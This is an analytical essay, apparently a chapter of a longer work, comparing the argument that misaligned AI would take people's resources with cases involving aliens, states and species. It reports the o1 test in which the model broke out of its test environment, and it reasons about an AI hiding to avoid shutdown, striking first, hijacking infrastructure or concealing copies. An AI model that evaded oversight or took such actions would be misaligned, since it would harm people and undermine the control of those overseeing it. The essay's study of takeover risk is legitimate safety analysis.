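Most game theorists who write about the choice between striking and holding back assume that everyone knows who the players are. Dam examined sixteen treatments of that choice, and ten had a fixed set of players. In space, no civilization could be sure that it had found all its neighbours, so Dam asks how much the possibility of an undiscovered one changes the choice.

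In the main example, a civilization has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. Each attempt to destroy the neighbour has a 90% chance of success. If nobody else gets involved, striking looks clearly better, because a civilization that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods, compared with 1.91 for one that does nothing.

Now add a stranger that destroys the aggressive neighbour by itself, then protects a civilization that held back and attacks one that struck. With that stranger around, holding back is much better. Dam proves that the choice that is best without strangers remains best, whatever else the civilization believes, only while the probability of a stranger getting involved is at most

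*m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Here *m* is the advantage of the choice when no strangers act, *a* is the chance of surviving a period without attacks, and *n* is the number of later periods. In the example, *m* is 0.722, *a* is 0.9 and *n* is 2, so the limit is 44.5%. With 200 later periods, the limit falls to 3.9%, because a stranger has much longer to help or harm.

If a stranger could be close enough to reply at once, the limit is below 50% for every choice, including cooperation, so the theorem isn't an argument for peace. A stranger might even make aggression the better choice. Dam describes a strike that reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks immediately. A strong enemy, now less confident of finding the striker alive, goes elsewhere. The striker can expect to survive for 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. The theorem also has to hold for every possible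 belief about the strangers, so a civilization with some idea of what they were like could reasonably strike even if it thought they would probably get involved.

Having more civilizations around doesn't make an attack much less likely if each of them would gain from it. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses several games based on Liu's novels. In one, many civilizations would all benefit if somebody destroyed a newly discovered planet, but each would rather leave the work to others. Suppose, in the standard version of this game, that each civilization gains 10 if the planet is destroyed, and that carrying out the attack reduces the attacker's gain by 1. The chance that at least one civilization attacks is then 99% with two civilizations and falls to about 90% with a great many, because each becomes much less likely to attack but there are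 more of them. Attacks in this game are anonymous, so the fear of punishment that Korhonen describes doesn't arise.

Discovering an alien civilization could also be reassuring. Jebari and Asker (2024), as Dam reports, argue that if we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that we hadn't found. Since none of them has attacked us, something must be holding them back. The absence of attacks would be evidence that we are safe even if we didn't know the reason for it, although whatever holds those civilizations back might not hold back a newcomer.

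Dam means the analysis to apply to any agents that can hurt each other without knowing who else is present, including programs on an open network. An AI considering an attack on people might not know about every other AI that could defend them or help it.

### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors expect aliens to behave in almost the opposite way. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they try to explain why humans appeared so early. The universe is about 14 billion years old, but the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years, so most of the time available for life to develop is still ahead.

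The puzzle gets worse if life must pass through several very unlikely stages, or "hard steps", to reach our level. With *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ, as long as that chance is small. If there are six, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. A planet that stays habitable for a trillion years would have about 64 trillion times the chance of one that stays habitable for five billion. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

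Hanson and his coauthors suggest that some civilizations, which he calls grabby, expand rapidly, visibly change the regions they take over, and stop new civilizations from developing there. These civilizations would eventually fill the universe, so any civilization that develops independently has to do so before then. This deadline would explain why we are here so early.

The model has three parameters:

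| Parameter | What it measures | How Hanson and his co-authors estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | How steeply the rate of new grabby civilizations rises with time | The number of hard steps in the history of life on Earth |
| Constant | How common grabby civilizations are | The date of humanity's arrival, treated as a typical date for one to begin |
| Speed | How fast they expand | The fact that we don't see any |

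Suppose a grabby civilization begins a billion light years away and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships after ten billion, so we could watch it coming for nine billion years. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the ships arrive only about 110 million years after the light. If grabby civilizations were common and slow, our sky would probably be full of them. It isn't, so they are either rare or fast. Our early appearance in the universe's history suggests that they aren't rare, so they are probably fast.

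Given these figures, the model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Much of this depends on the single date of our own arrival, and on whether planets around small, long-lived stars are suitable for advanced life. Many of those stars give off violent flares, which might make advanced life there impossible, and in that case we may not be early. Still, the model shows how the sky could look empty even if alien civilizations occupied half the universe.

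### Same wishes, opposite behaviour

Liu's civilizations hide while Hanson's expand visibly, although both kinds could want the same things. Either would like to survive and could use more matter and energy. Instrumental convergence doesn't determine whether a civilization will hide or expand, because two of the means on Bostrom's list, self-preservation and resource acquisition, conflict here. Taking more resources makes a civilization easier to find, so it has to leave most of them alone to stay hidden.

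Even the wish to survive can favour either hiding or expanding, depending on how well enemies can trace one colony to the others. Suppose a civilization hiding around one star has a 5% chance of destruction, while if it spread visibly to ten stars, each colony would have a 50% chance. If the colonies' fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so expanding is much safer. But if an enemy that finds one colony can trace and destroy all the others, expanding carries a 50% risk and hiding is safer.

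A civilization might also try to expand without drawing attention. A Daily Maverick column (2024) that takes the danger from aliens seriously follows the British astronomer royal Martin Rees and others in supposing that advanced aliens would be machines. These machines might compress their signals until we couldn't tell them from noise. Hanson and his co-authors allow that grabby civilizations may change the look of their territory only slightly. If so, they could be expanding more slowly than estimated, and astronomers might find faint arcs across the sky at their borders.

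Expanding quietly is physically difficult, though, because anything that uses energy gives off heat. One of Dam's premises is that a civilization's equipment takes up space and is never perfectly cold, so others could in principle detect it. In 2015 a team led by the astronomer Roger Griffith reported that they had searched infrared images of about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat and found none in which a civilization could be using more than 85% of the starlight. A quiet civilization would have to use far less than that, which again means giving up resources for safety.

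A weak AI in danger of being shut down might likewise do better by staying small and inconspicuous. But a weak civilization has reason to fear both aliens that hide and aliens that expand. Those that hide might destroy it if they notice it, and those that expand might want its planet.

### Is the conclusion absurd?

Ordinary companies haven't wiped out humanity and France hasn't seized Monaco, but we have no similar evidence about advanced aliens, because nobody has met any. We also wouldn't be here to discuss their record if they had taken the Earth before humans evolved.

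Someone who finds the five steps convincing therefore has little reason to make an exception for aliens. The aliens' goals might have nothing to do with ours, and they would probably be far ahead of us, since two civilizations are unlikely to develop at the same moment in billions of years. Daily Maverick accepts that such aliens might conquer or displace us, much as people have done to others, or destroy us just by broadcasting malicious code.

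Some people who worry about AI have even used aliens to make their case. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists asked readers of *The Independent* to imagine a message from a superior alien civilization saying it would arrive in a few decades. They thought humanity probably wouldn't just reply that it would leave the lights on, but was responding to AI in more or less that way. The comparison persuades only readers who already think the arrival of superior aliens would be dangerous, and the scientists evidently expected most readers to think so.

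The satirical post draws a different conclusion, that aliens are on their way now. That is absurd, but it doesn't follow from any of the five steps. It also assumes that hostile aliens are close enough to reach us soon, and Hanania points out that any aliens must be very far away. The argument about AI similarly assumes that people will build the dangerous kind of AI, and that assumption needs support from evidence about AI.

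The fact that we don't see aliens is also some evidence that none will arrive soon. If a grabby civilization started at least a million light years away, expands at nine tenths of the speed of light, and isn't visible yet, it is more than 110,000 years from reaching us. This assumes we would recognise it if we saw it. It also doesn't cover a civilization hidden in our own galaxy, but Korhonen argues that very old and hostile ones would have had time to station machines around most stars, and would have been foolish to wait to attack until we had radio telescopes and nuclear weapons.

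Even in Hanson's model, where the universe is half full of expanding civilizations, aliens give us little to worry about at present. If we were certain to meet one of these civilizations within 200 million years, and equally likely to do so in any century, the chance of meeting one this century would be 1 in 2 million. Hanania considers a 4% risk from AI worth working on, and that is 80,000 times as high. So a person can consistently accept that advanced aliens would be dangerous, yet worry about AI and not about them.

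## Does it matter that AI is close by and uses the same resources as people?

Any aliens are very far away, whereas AI runs on computers that share power grids with homes and hospitals. This difference is relevant to the rivalry step because people can compete for a resource only with something that can reach it. The difference is undoubtedly real, and nobody invented it to escape a parody.

Nearness doesn't distinguish AI from the other parallel cases, though. France borders Monaco, zebra mussels grow on top of native ones, and corporations are made of people. Each also depends on the same physical resources as its neighbours. Most corporations, states and introduced species still don't ruin their neighbours, so being close and needing the same resources can't be enough to cause catastrophe.

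Being close can even make peace easier. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes wolves that live among baboons and leave the baboons' young alone, probably because the baboons help them find rodents. People could eradicate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Both arrangements require contact between the species, but they also depend on the spared species being useful, and an advanced AI might not need anything from people.

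### What AI and people both use

Electricity is the most obvious shared resource. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total given in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. AI's own share was smaller, because data centres also run services such as email and film streaming. But electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% that year, compared with 17% for all data centres.

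The first of these reports projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The agency's outlook in November 2026 put the figure at about 1,000. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported the agency's concern about the strain on power grids.

AI also uses a lot of money. The largest technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. Some of the money goes to batteries and to minerals for power electronics, which electric cars also need.

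Land and water use matter more locally than globally. If solar farms supplied all 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, they would need to produce an average of 114 gigawatts. At an average of 10 watts per square metre, they would cover about 11,400 square kilometres, which is slightly more than Jamaica but less than 0.01% of the world's land. Many data centres also evaporate water to cool their servers, which is a bigger problem in a dry valley than beside a large lake.

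AI needs some things that people don't. One is high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, which the IEA expects to be in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Another is intense cooling, because by 2027 a single fridge-sized rack of AI servers could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. People need food and clean air, which a computer can do without, and a computer can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than people can.

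If an AI and people need different things, they compete less directly, just as two species compete less if they eat different plants. But the AI then has less reason to protect what people need. Two farmers who drink from the same well both want to keep it clean. An AI that doesn't drink or breathe would protect the water and air only if it cared about people or had something to lose from pollution.

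### Who is competing with whom?

None of these figures is evidence that AI itself competes with people. A data centre uses electricity because people want to use AI to write software or make videos, and somebody pays for the service. If a new data centre raises a household's electricity bill, the household is competing with those users and the company that serves them. It would be competing with other people in the same way if a new aluminium smelter raised the bill.

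Electricity use has grown because demand for AI has grown. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But the main AI companies reported that their active users had tripled in a year and their revenue had grown fivefold. People have also started using AI for more demanding tasks, such as video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

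We can tell the two kinds of competition apart by asking what would happen if people stopped wanting the service. Today, the company would switch off the servers to save money. If an AI kept acquiring electricity for a goal of its own after its last customer left, it would be competing with people in the sense the rivalry step requires.

Even two users of the same grid may not be rivals. Suppose ten equal customers share a grid's fixed costs of 100, so each pays 10. A data centre then joins and uses as much power as two of them. If the grid has power to spare, the costs are split into twelve shares and each original customer pays about 8.3. If the grid has to build a power station that adds 40 to its costs, each pays about 11.7. Whether the data centre helps or hurts the other customers depends on how easily supply can grow.

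The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could also save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, more than three times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030, though the savings include fuels as well as electricity.

Today's figures show that an AI with goals of its own would start out on the same grids as people and depend on machines that use a growing share of the world's electricity. But they don't establish the rivalry step for such an AI.

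### Would AI leave for space?

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often argue that superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us. It also produces far more energy than the Earth receives. If the Earth has radius *R* and its distance from the Sun is *d*, the fraction of sunlight that reaches it is

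π*R*²/(4π*d*²) = (*R*/2*d*)².

With Earth's radius *R* at 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun *d* at 150 million kilometres, Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that could build in space could use nearly all the rest, without having to deal with rain, rust or strong gravity.

Even an AI that would rather live among the asteroids would have to get there first. Aliens who reached us would already have spacecraft and could choose among many planets and asteroids. A new AI would have no spacecraft, and nearly every mine, power station and rocket it could use belongs to somebody. It would therefore have a use for the Earth's resources before it left, just as people mine iron ore in Australia although the asteroid belt has plenty of iron. Nearness matters to the argument mainly because it makes human resources the first ones within the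 AI's reach.

Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that people would be in danger even after AI reached space. He imagines superintelligent AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. Leaving a hole so that sunlight could still reach the Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you that much, but this doesn't mean he will, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of AI and the Earth's sunlight.

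People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. The economic law of comparative advantage shows that a country can gain from trade even with a country that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. To have 30 hot dogs and 30 buns each without trading, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

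This calculation compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Suppose people could use the Earth's sunlight to make goods worth 3 to an AI, and the AI could use the same sunlight to make goods worth 50. The AI would gain at most 3 by trading for our goods and 50 by taking our sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work could be worth less than its hay.

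His argument refutes the claim it was aimed at. An AI that can always use more sunlight still has a use for our share, even if it has plenty elsewhere. So the rivalry step can remain true of such an AI however much of space it controls. But the argument doesn't show that any AI will be indifferent to people, or that it will be able to take what it likes without risk.

### Caring a little

Some readers objected to the choice of Arnault. He has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he gives to causes he cares about, which is Yudkowsky's point. Another reader thought it mattered that people would be asking to keep something they already had, since Arnault could grant that request without giving $77 to everyone on Earth.

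A more serious objection is that if the AI would gain so little by taking the Earth, it would need very little reason to leave the planet alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of the world's economic output is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that to protect animals they will never see.

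Let *g* be what the AI would gain by taking the Earth, *w* the value it places on people's survival, and *ℓ* what it would expect to lose through resistance or punishment. It does better by sparing us when

*w* + *ℓ* > *g*.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI takes the Earth if *w* and *ℓ* are both zero, however small *g* is. Christiano replies that when *g* is a billionth of the AI's resources, even a slight concern for people could make *w* larger than *g*. They agree about the size of the Solar System but disagree about whether *w* would be zero, which is a question about the no-restraint step.

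In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar estimate of how much an AI would lose by sparing people. He thinks most of the loss would come from delay, because the AI would have to expand its industry more carefully, and that the delay would probably be less than a month. If an AI expected to use the Sun's energy for another five billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 60 billion of that energy. He gives a 70% chance that an AI that had taken over would have some small motivation to keep people alive, sufficient to stop its industrial expansion from killing most of them.

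A small motivation to protect people might not be enough if the AI were impatient. If it valued each month's results 1% less than the previous month's, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it achieved by 1%, rather than by a tiny fraction. Competition between AI systems could have a similar effect. Suppose two equal rivals each double their industry every two months, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its share of the total would fall from 50% to about 41%, so it might consider the pause too risky.

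Sparing people could also take more resources than leaving a hole in a Dyson sphere. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if an AI were taking the Earth apart, air and food would no longer be freely available, and an AI that would pay a dollar for your survival wouldn't pay for a new habitat. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only slight concern for people might keep them alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Or it might care about something that only resembles human welfare, and replace us with whatever it preferred.

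If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die on average, and he puts the chance of human extinction at 25%. Some of those deaths would occur during the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AI win. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone. Neither side has data on how much a superintelligent AI would care about people, so Greenblatt's percentages are best read as an expression of his uncertainty.

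### AI that wants only so much

Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI that wants nearly all the sunlight. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts to achieve its goal could leave the rest.

He doubts we can count on this. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and a system that gives up easily won't do that. He cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024, in which o1 had to break into another computer to read a hidden piece of text. The computer had failed to start because of a bug, but o1 found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the computer and had it print the text.

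This shows that o1 was persistent, but an agent can be persistent about a limited goal. A plumber may struggle all day with a leak and go home when it stops. Reading the hidden text was also a limited goal, and we have no sign from the incident that o1 wanted anything else afterward. Demand for AI that works hard on difficult problems is therefore weaker evidence for insatiable AI than Yudkowsky suggests.

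His more technical reasons are more relevant. The easiest way for a lazy AI to achieve its goal might be to build a second AI that isn't lazy. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, at least one may well be open-ended. For instance, if each has an independent 3% chance of being open-ended, there is a 95% chance that at least one is.

But the same reasoning could support Christiano. If each of the hundred wants also had a 3% chance of including some concern for people, the AI would probably care about people to some degree. Yudkowsky could reply that concern for people as they actually are is much less likely to arise by chance than a use for more energy, because it is much more specific. That seems plausible, but it depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, not on how much sunlight there is.

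He has a stronger reply when there are many AI systems. AI being easily satisfied would keep people safe only if this were true of every system powerful enough to take the Earth's resources, or if the easily satisfied systems restrained the rest.

### Harm as a side effect

An AI could also harm people without wanting anything they have, just as beavers harm a forest when they flood it to make a pond. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

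Waste heat is a good example, because no machine can avoid producing it. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the current amount at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is negligible beside the 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. In their simple model, extra heat *Q* raises the planet's average temperature by

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × (∜(1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*)) − 1),

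where *T*₀ is the temperature without the extra heat (288 kelvin, or about 15°C), *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and *A* is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3).

Warming of 12 degrees could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people to live in. In this model, that much warming requires a *Q* of about 42, roughly a thousand times today's figure. Reaching that level would take about 700 years if energy use grew by 1% a year, or 73 years if it grew by 10%.

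Solar power heats the planet less, because most of the sunlight would have warmed it anyway. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. But even with perfect panels, reaching a *Q* of 42 this way would require covering about 41% of the Earth's surface, so people would notice the loss of land long before they noticed the heat.

An AI that heated the Earth in this way would use up the planet's limited ability to shed heat, even if it didn't want our land, food or electricity. An agreement to respect people's property wouldn't prevent this unless it also made the AI pay for the damage. But overheating would give an AI with large ambitions a reason to move its industry into space, where it could spread its radiators over a much larger area.

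In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would stand by while explosive industrial growth killed them. He thinks they would fight back unless they had lost all their power almost at once, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, harm that begins as a side effect would soon turn into a conflict, and the outcome would depend on which side was stronger.

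### The same river, different outcomes

The rivalry step is therefore plausible for any AI on Earth that wants vastly more energy or material than it has, but much less plausible for an AI with modest needs, which might use no more than an ordinary business.

Nearness and overlap don't settle the advantage step, however. Imagine two copies of the bolt factory's AI, equally close to a town and with the same goal, that both want water from the river the town depends on. One runs on a grid that the townspeople can switch off. The other has its own power station and defences that nobody can get through. The first would do better to buy its share of the water, while the second might gain more by taking the whole river. Nearness can also make an AI easier to stop, because one close enough to take the town's water may also be close enough for the townspeople to unplug.

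Closeness and shared resources also don't settle the no-restraint step. If the second AI cared enough about the townspeople, it would leave them their water, even though it would be just as close to the river and have just as much use for the water.

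## Does the speed of AI change the comparison?

The townspeople can protect their river by switching off the grid, but only while the bolt factory's AI still depends on grid power. If the AI needs ten years to build its own power station, they have plenty of time to notice and object, but if it needs only a week, they may find out too late. Speed could therefore make AI more dangerous than corporations, states or weeds, but "speed" can mean at least three things: how fast a system thinks and acts, how fast it multiplies, and how fast its abilities grow.

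### Thinking, multiplying and improving

One difference on Arbital's list is that a corporation thinks only as fast as its staff. The same is true of a government. Suppose an AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person. If a regulator takes 30 days to respond to something the AI has done, the AI has the equivalent of about four years to prepare. A snake can strike faster than a person can move, but it can't use that speed to plan.

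A company that wants another thousand engineers has to find and train them, and a country needs about twenty years to raise a new adult. Many species multiply much faster; a single zebra mussel, for example, can release hundreds of thousands of eggs in a year. An AI developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did before June, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent can spend a day producing nothing useful, so this doesn't mean that research went three times as fast, but few companies could add human staff as quickly as OpenAI added agent hours.

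Species gain new abilities over many generations. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid shifts in economic power between states as "exceedingly rare". Some corporations grow much faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. But both companies sell AI, and a tenfold increase in revenue doesn't make a company ten times better at planning.

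Corporations and states are usually slow to react, multiply and improve. Species may react and multiply quickly, but they don't improve quickly. An AI that did all three quickly would have no close precedent.

### Why a fast shift can prevent a deal

Speed matters partly because of the commitment problem, which Fearon used to explain wars between states and Goldstein expects to arise between people and AI. Suppose people and an AI are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and people's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.1. A war now would settle both periods and cost people 0.3, so on average it is worth

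0.7 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.1.

If humans keep the peace, they can expect at most the whole of this period's prize, worth 1.0, because an AI that bargained as hard as possible could leave them nothing next period. They do better by fighting now, as a declining state would.

If humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.6, fighting next period would be worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to them, so the AI would have to leave them at least that much. Peace can then be worth 1.3 to them, which is better than war. The AI is still getting stronger, but slowly enough that a deal is still possible.

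The AI might not drive such a hard bargain. If a war next period would cost it 0.3 too, it could expect only 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from fighting, so it could credibly promise people the other 0.4. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4 even after the steep fall. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that promises like this aren't always enough. In his general result, deals break down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version, power shifts once, both sides care a great deal about the future, and war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute. If the weakening side's chance of winning falls by Δ, it prefers to fight when

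Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If *d* is 0.3, a fall of 0.6 makes the left-hand side 0.42, so there is a war. A fall of 0.1 makes it 0.07, so a deal is possible.

The same total decline in people's chance of winning a war can be less dangerous if it takes longer. Suppose there are seven prizes, one per period, and war destroys 30% of the value of those that remain. People's chance of winning is again 0.7 at first, so fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 7 = 3.43 to them. If their chance drops to 0.1 after one period, the AI could then get 3.78 of the remaining 6 by fighting. It can credibly promise them at most 2.22, so even if they also get the whole first prize, peace is worth only 3.22 to them, and they fight. If their chance instead falls by 0.1 each period, the AI can keep the peace by giving them 0.91 in the first period, 0.77 in the second, and so on down to 0.07 in the last. At every point,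 the shares they have yet to receive are worth exactly as much to them as fighting.

A slow decline can prevent a war, but people still end up with almost nothing in the last period. If many more periods follow, it may not prevent the war either, because a few good years wouldn't make up for having almost nothing afterward.

In these examples people attack first, but an AI that expected an attack would have a reason to strike before they did. People might also fail to notice the shift, in which case they wouldn't start a war but would lose most of what they had.

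Rapid shifts in power don't always lead to war between states. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq developing nuclear weapons, but the United States never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it building up its arsenal. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't simply limit its own future power, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. An AI could accept similar limits, but people would need a way to check that it was keeping to them, which would be harder than checking for tanks because copies of a program are easier to hide.

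### How fast AI is improving

OpenAI's agents have become much better at research tasks. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the company estimated in November that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. But the mix of tasks changed, so part of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

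The results also varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. For each of eight AI research tasks, the model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran them. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task by a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. This figure is uncertain because there were so few tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

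Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. At the new rate, it would increase 16-fold in a year. But models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, or growing by about 77% a year. Anyone who cites TasteVal as evidence of explosive or steady progress should therefore say which measure they mean.

TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But a brilliant idea that no human had would score badly, so the test measures resemblance to human researchers better than it measures quality.

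More direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment to support this, and the public can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

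### Feedback loops and bottlenecks

If AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, progress could keep accelerating. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. Grace replies that feedback loops can run at very different rates. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this alone doesn't produce explosive progress.

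Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first takes 12 months to design its successor. If every improvement is equally hard, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and all later generations arrive within two years of the start. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes 12 months. If each is three times as hard, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. All three cases have a feedback loop, so whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the problems get harder.

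Progress also depends on the parts of research that AI can't speed up. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, making the thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would make it only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says a shortage of computing power may also matter more.

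Some recent gains may be hard to repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets. Developers can't keep increasing that share forever.

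Work outside the computer usually takes longer. The factory AI might design a new production line overnight and then wait a year for permits, concrete and machines. Faster thinking can't make patients in a clinical trial recover sooner. Every new copy of an AI also needs chips and electricity.

But these physical limits slow down building infrastructure more than seizing it. If a data centre takes two years to build and a day to hijack, an AI in a hurry has an extra reason to hijack one. The limits make it harder for an AI to build an army or a separate economy before anyone notices, but they also make the factories and power stations that people already own more valuable to it.

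### Will human defences keep up?

In Powell's model, only relative power matters, so a faster AI causes no commitment problem if people's defences improve at the same rate. Grace argues that we should compare a new AI with people who have the best available AI tools, not people working alone. An AI that could have robbed any bank in 2020 might fail to rob a bank whose security runs on a nearly as capable system. People also own almost all the chips and power stations, which gives them a large initial advantage.

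Defences can still lag behind attacks because they depend on people. Suppose an attack takes 10 hours, while the response takes 10 hours of analysis plus 48 hours for managers to approve it. If AI makes the attack and the analysis ten times as fast, the attack takes one hour and the response takes 49. The managers could let an AI approve the response, but they would have to trust that AI.

Research into whether people can trust AI may speed up less than research that makes it more capable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Better models may close this gap, but OpenAI warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

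People could also slow down the development of AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to do so voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. By Powell's reasoning, a slower shift in power would leave more room for deals. But restricting one system may just move the work to another. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, it cut the chips it used for reinforcement learning on them by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips.

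### Speed without a motive

Speed mainly supports the advantage step, because it makes seizure more likely to succeed and deals harder to rely on. Fast growth also somewhat supports the rivalry step, because an AI that multiplies quickly can use more electricity and chips. A state that could double its army every week would alarm its neighbours for the same reasons, so defenders of the argument aren't making an exception for AI when they appeal to speed.

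But speed doesn't support the pursuit or no-restraint steps. A pocket calculator does sums far faster than any accountant but doesn't compete with accountants for anything. An AI could design medicines a thousand times as fast as a chemist, run in a million copies and improve every week, and still want nothing beyond answering the question it has been given. Companies might use it to compete with one another, but the AI itself wouldn't compete with anyone.

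The two-period example also assumes that the AI wants the prize. If it doesn't, people can keep everything in both periods, and peace is worth 2 to them however strong the AI becomes. But they might still attack the AI if they wrongly believed that it wanted the prize.

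## Can resource-seeking in AI be detected, and what has been observed?

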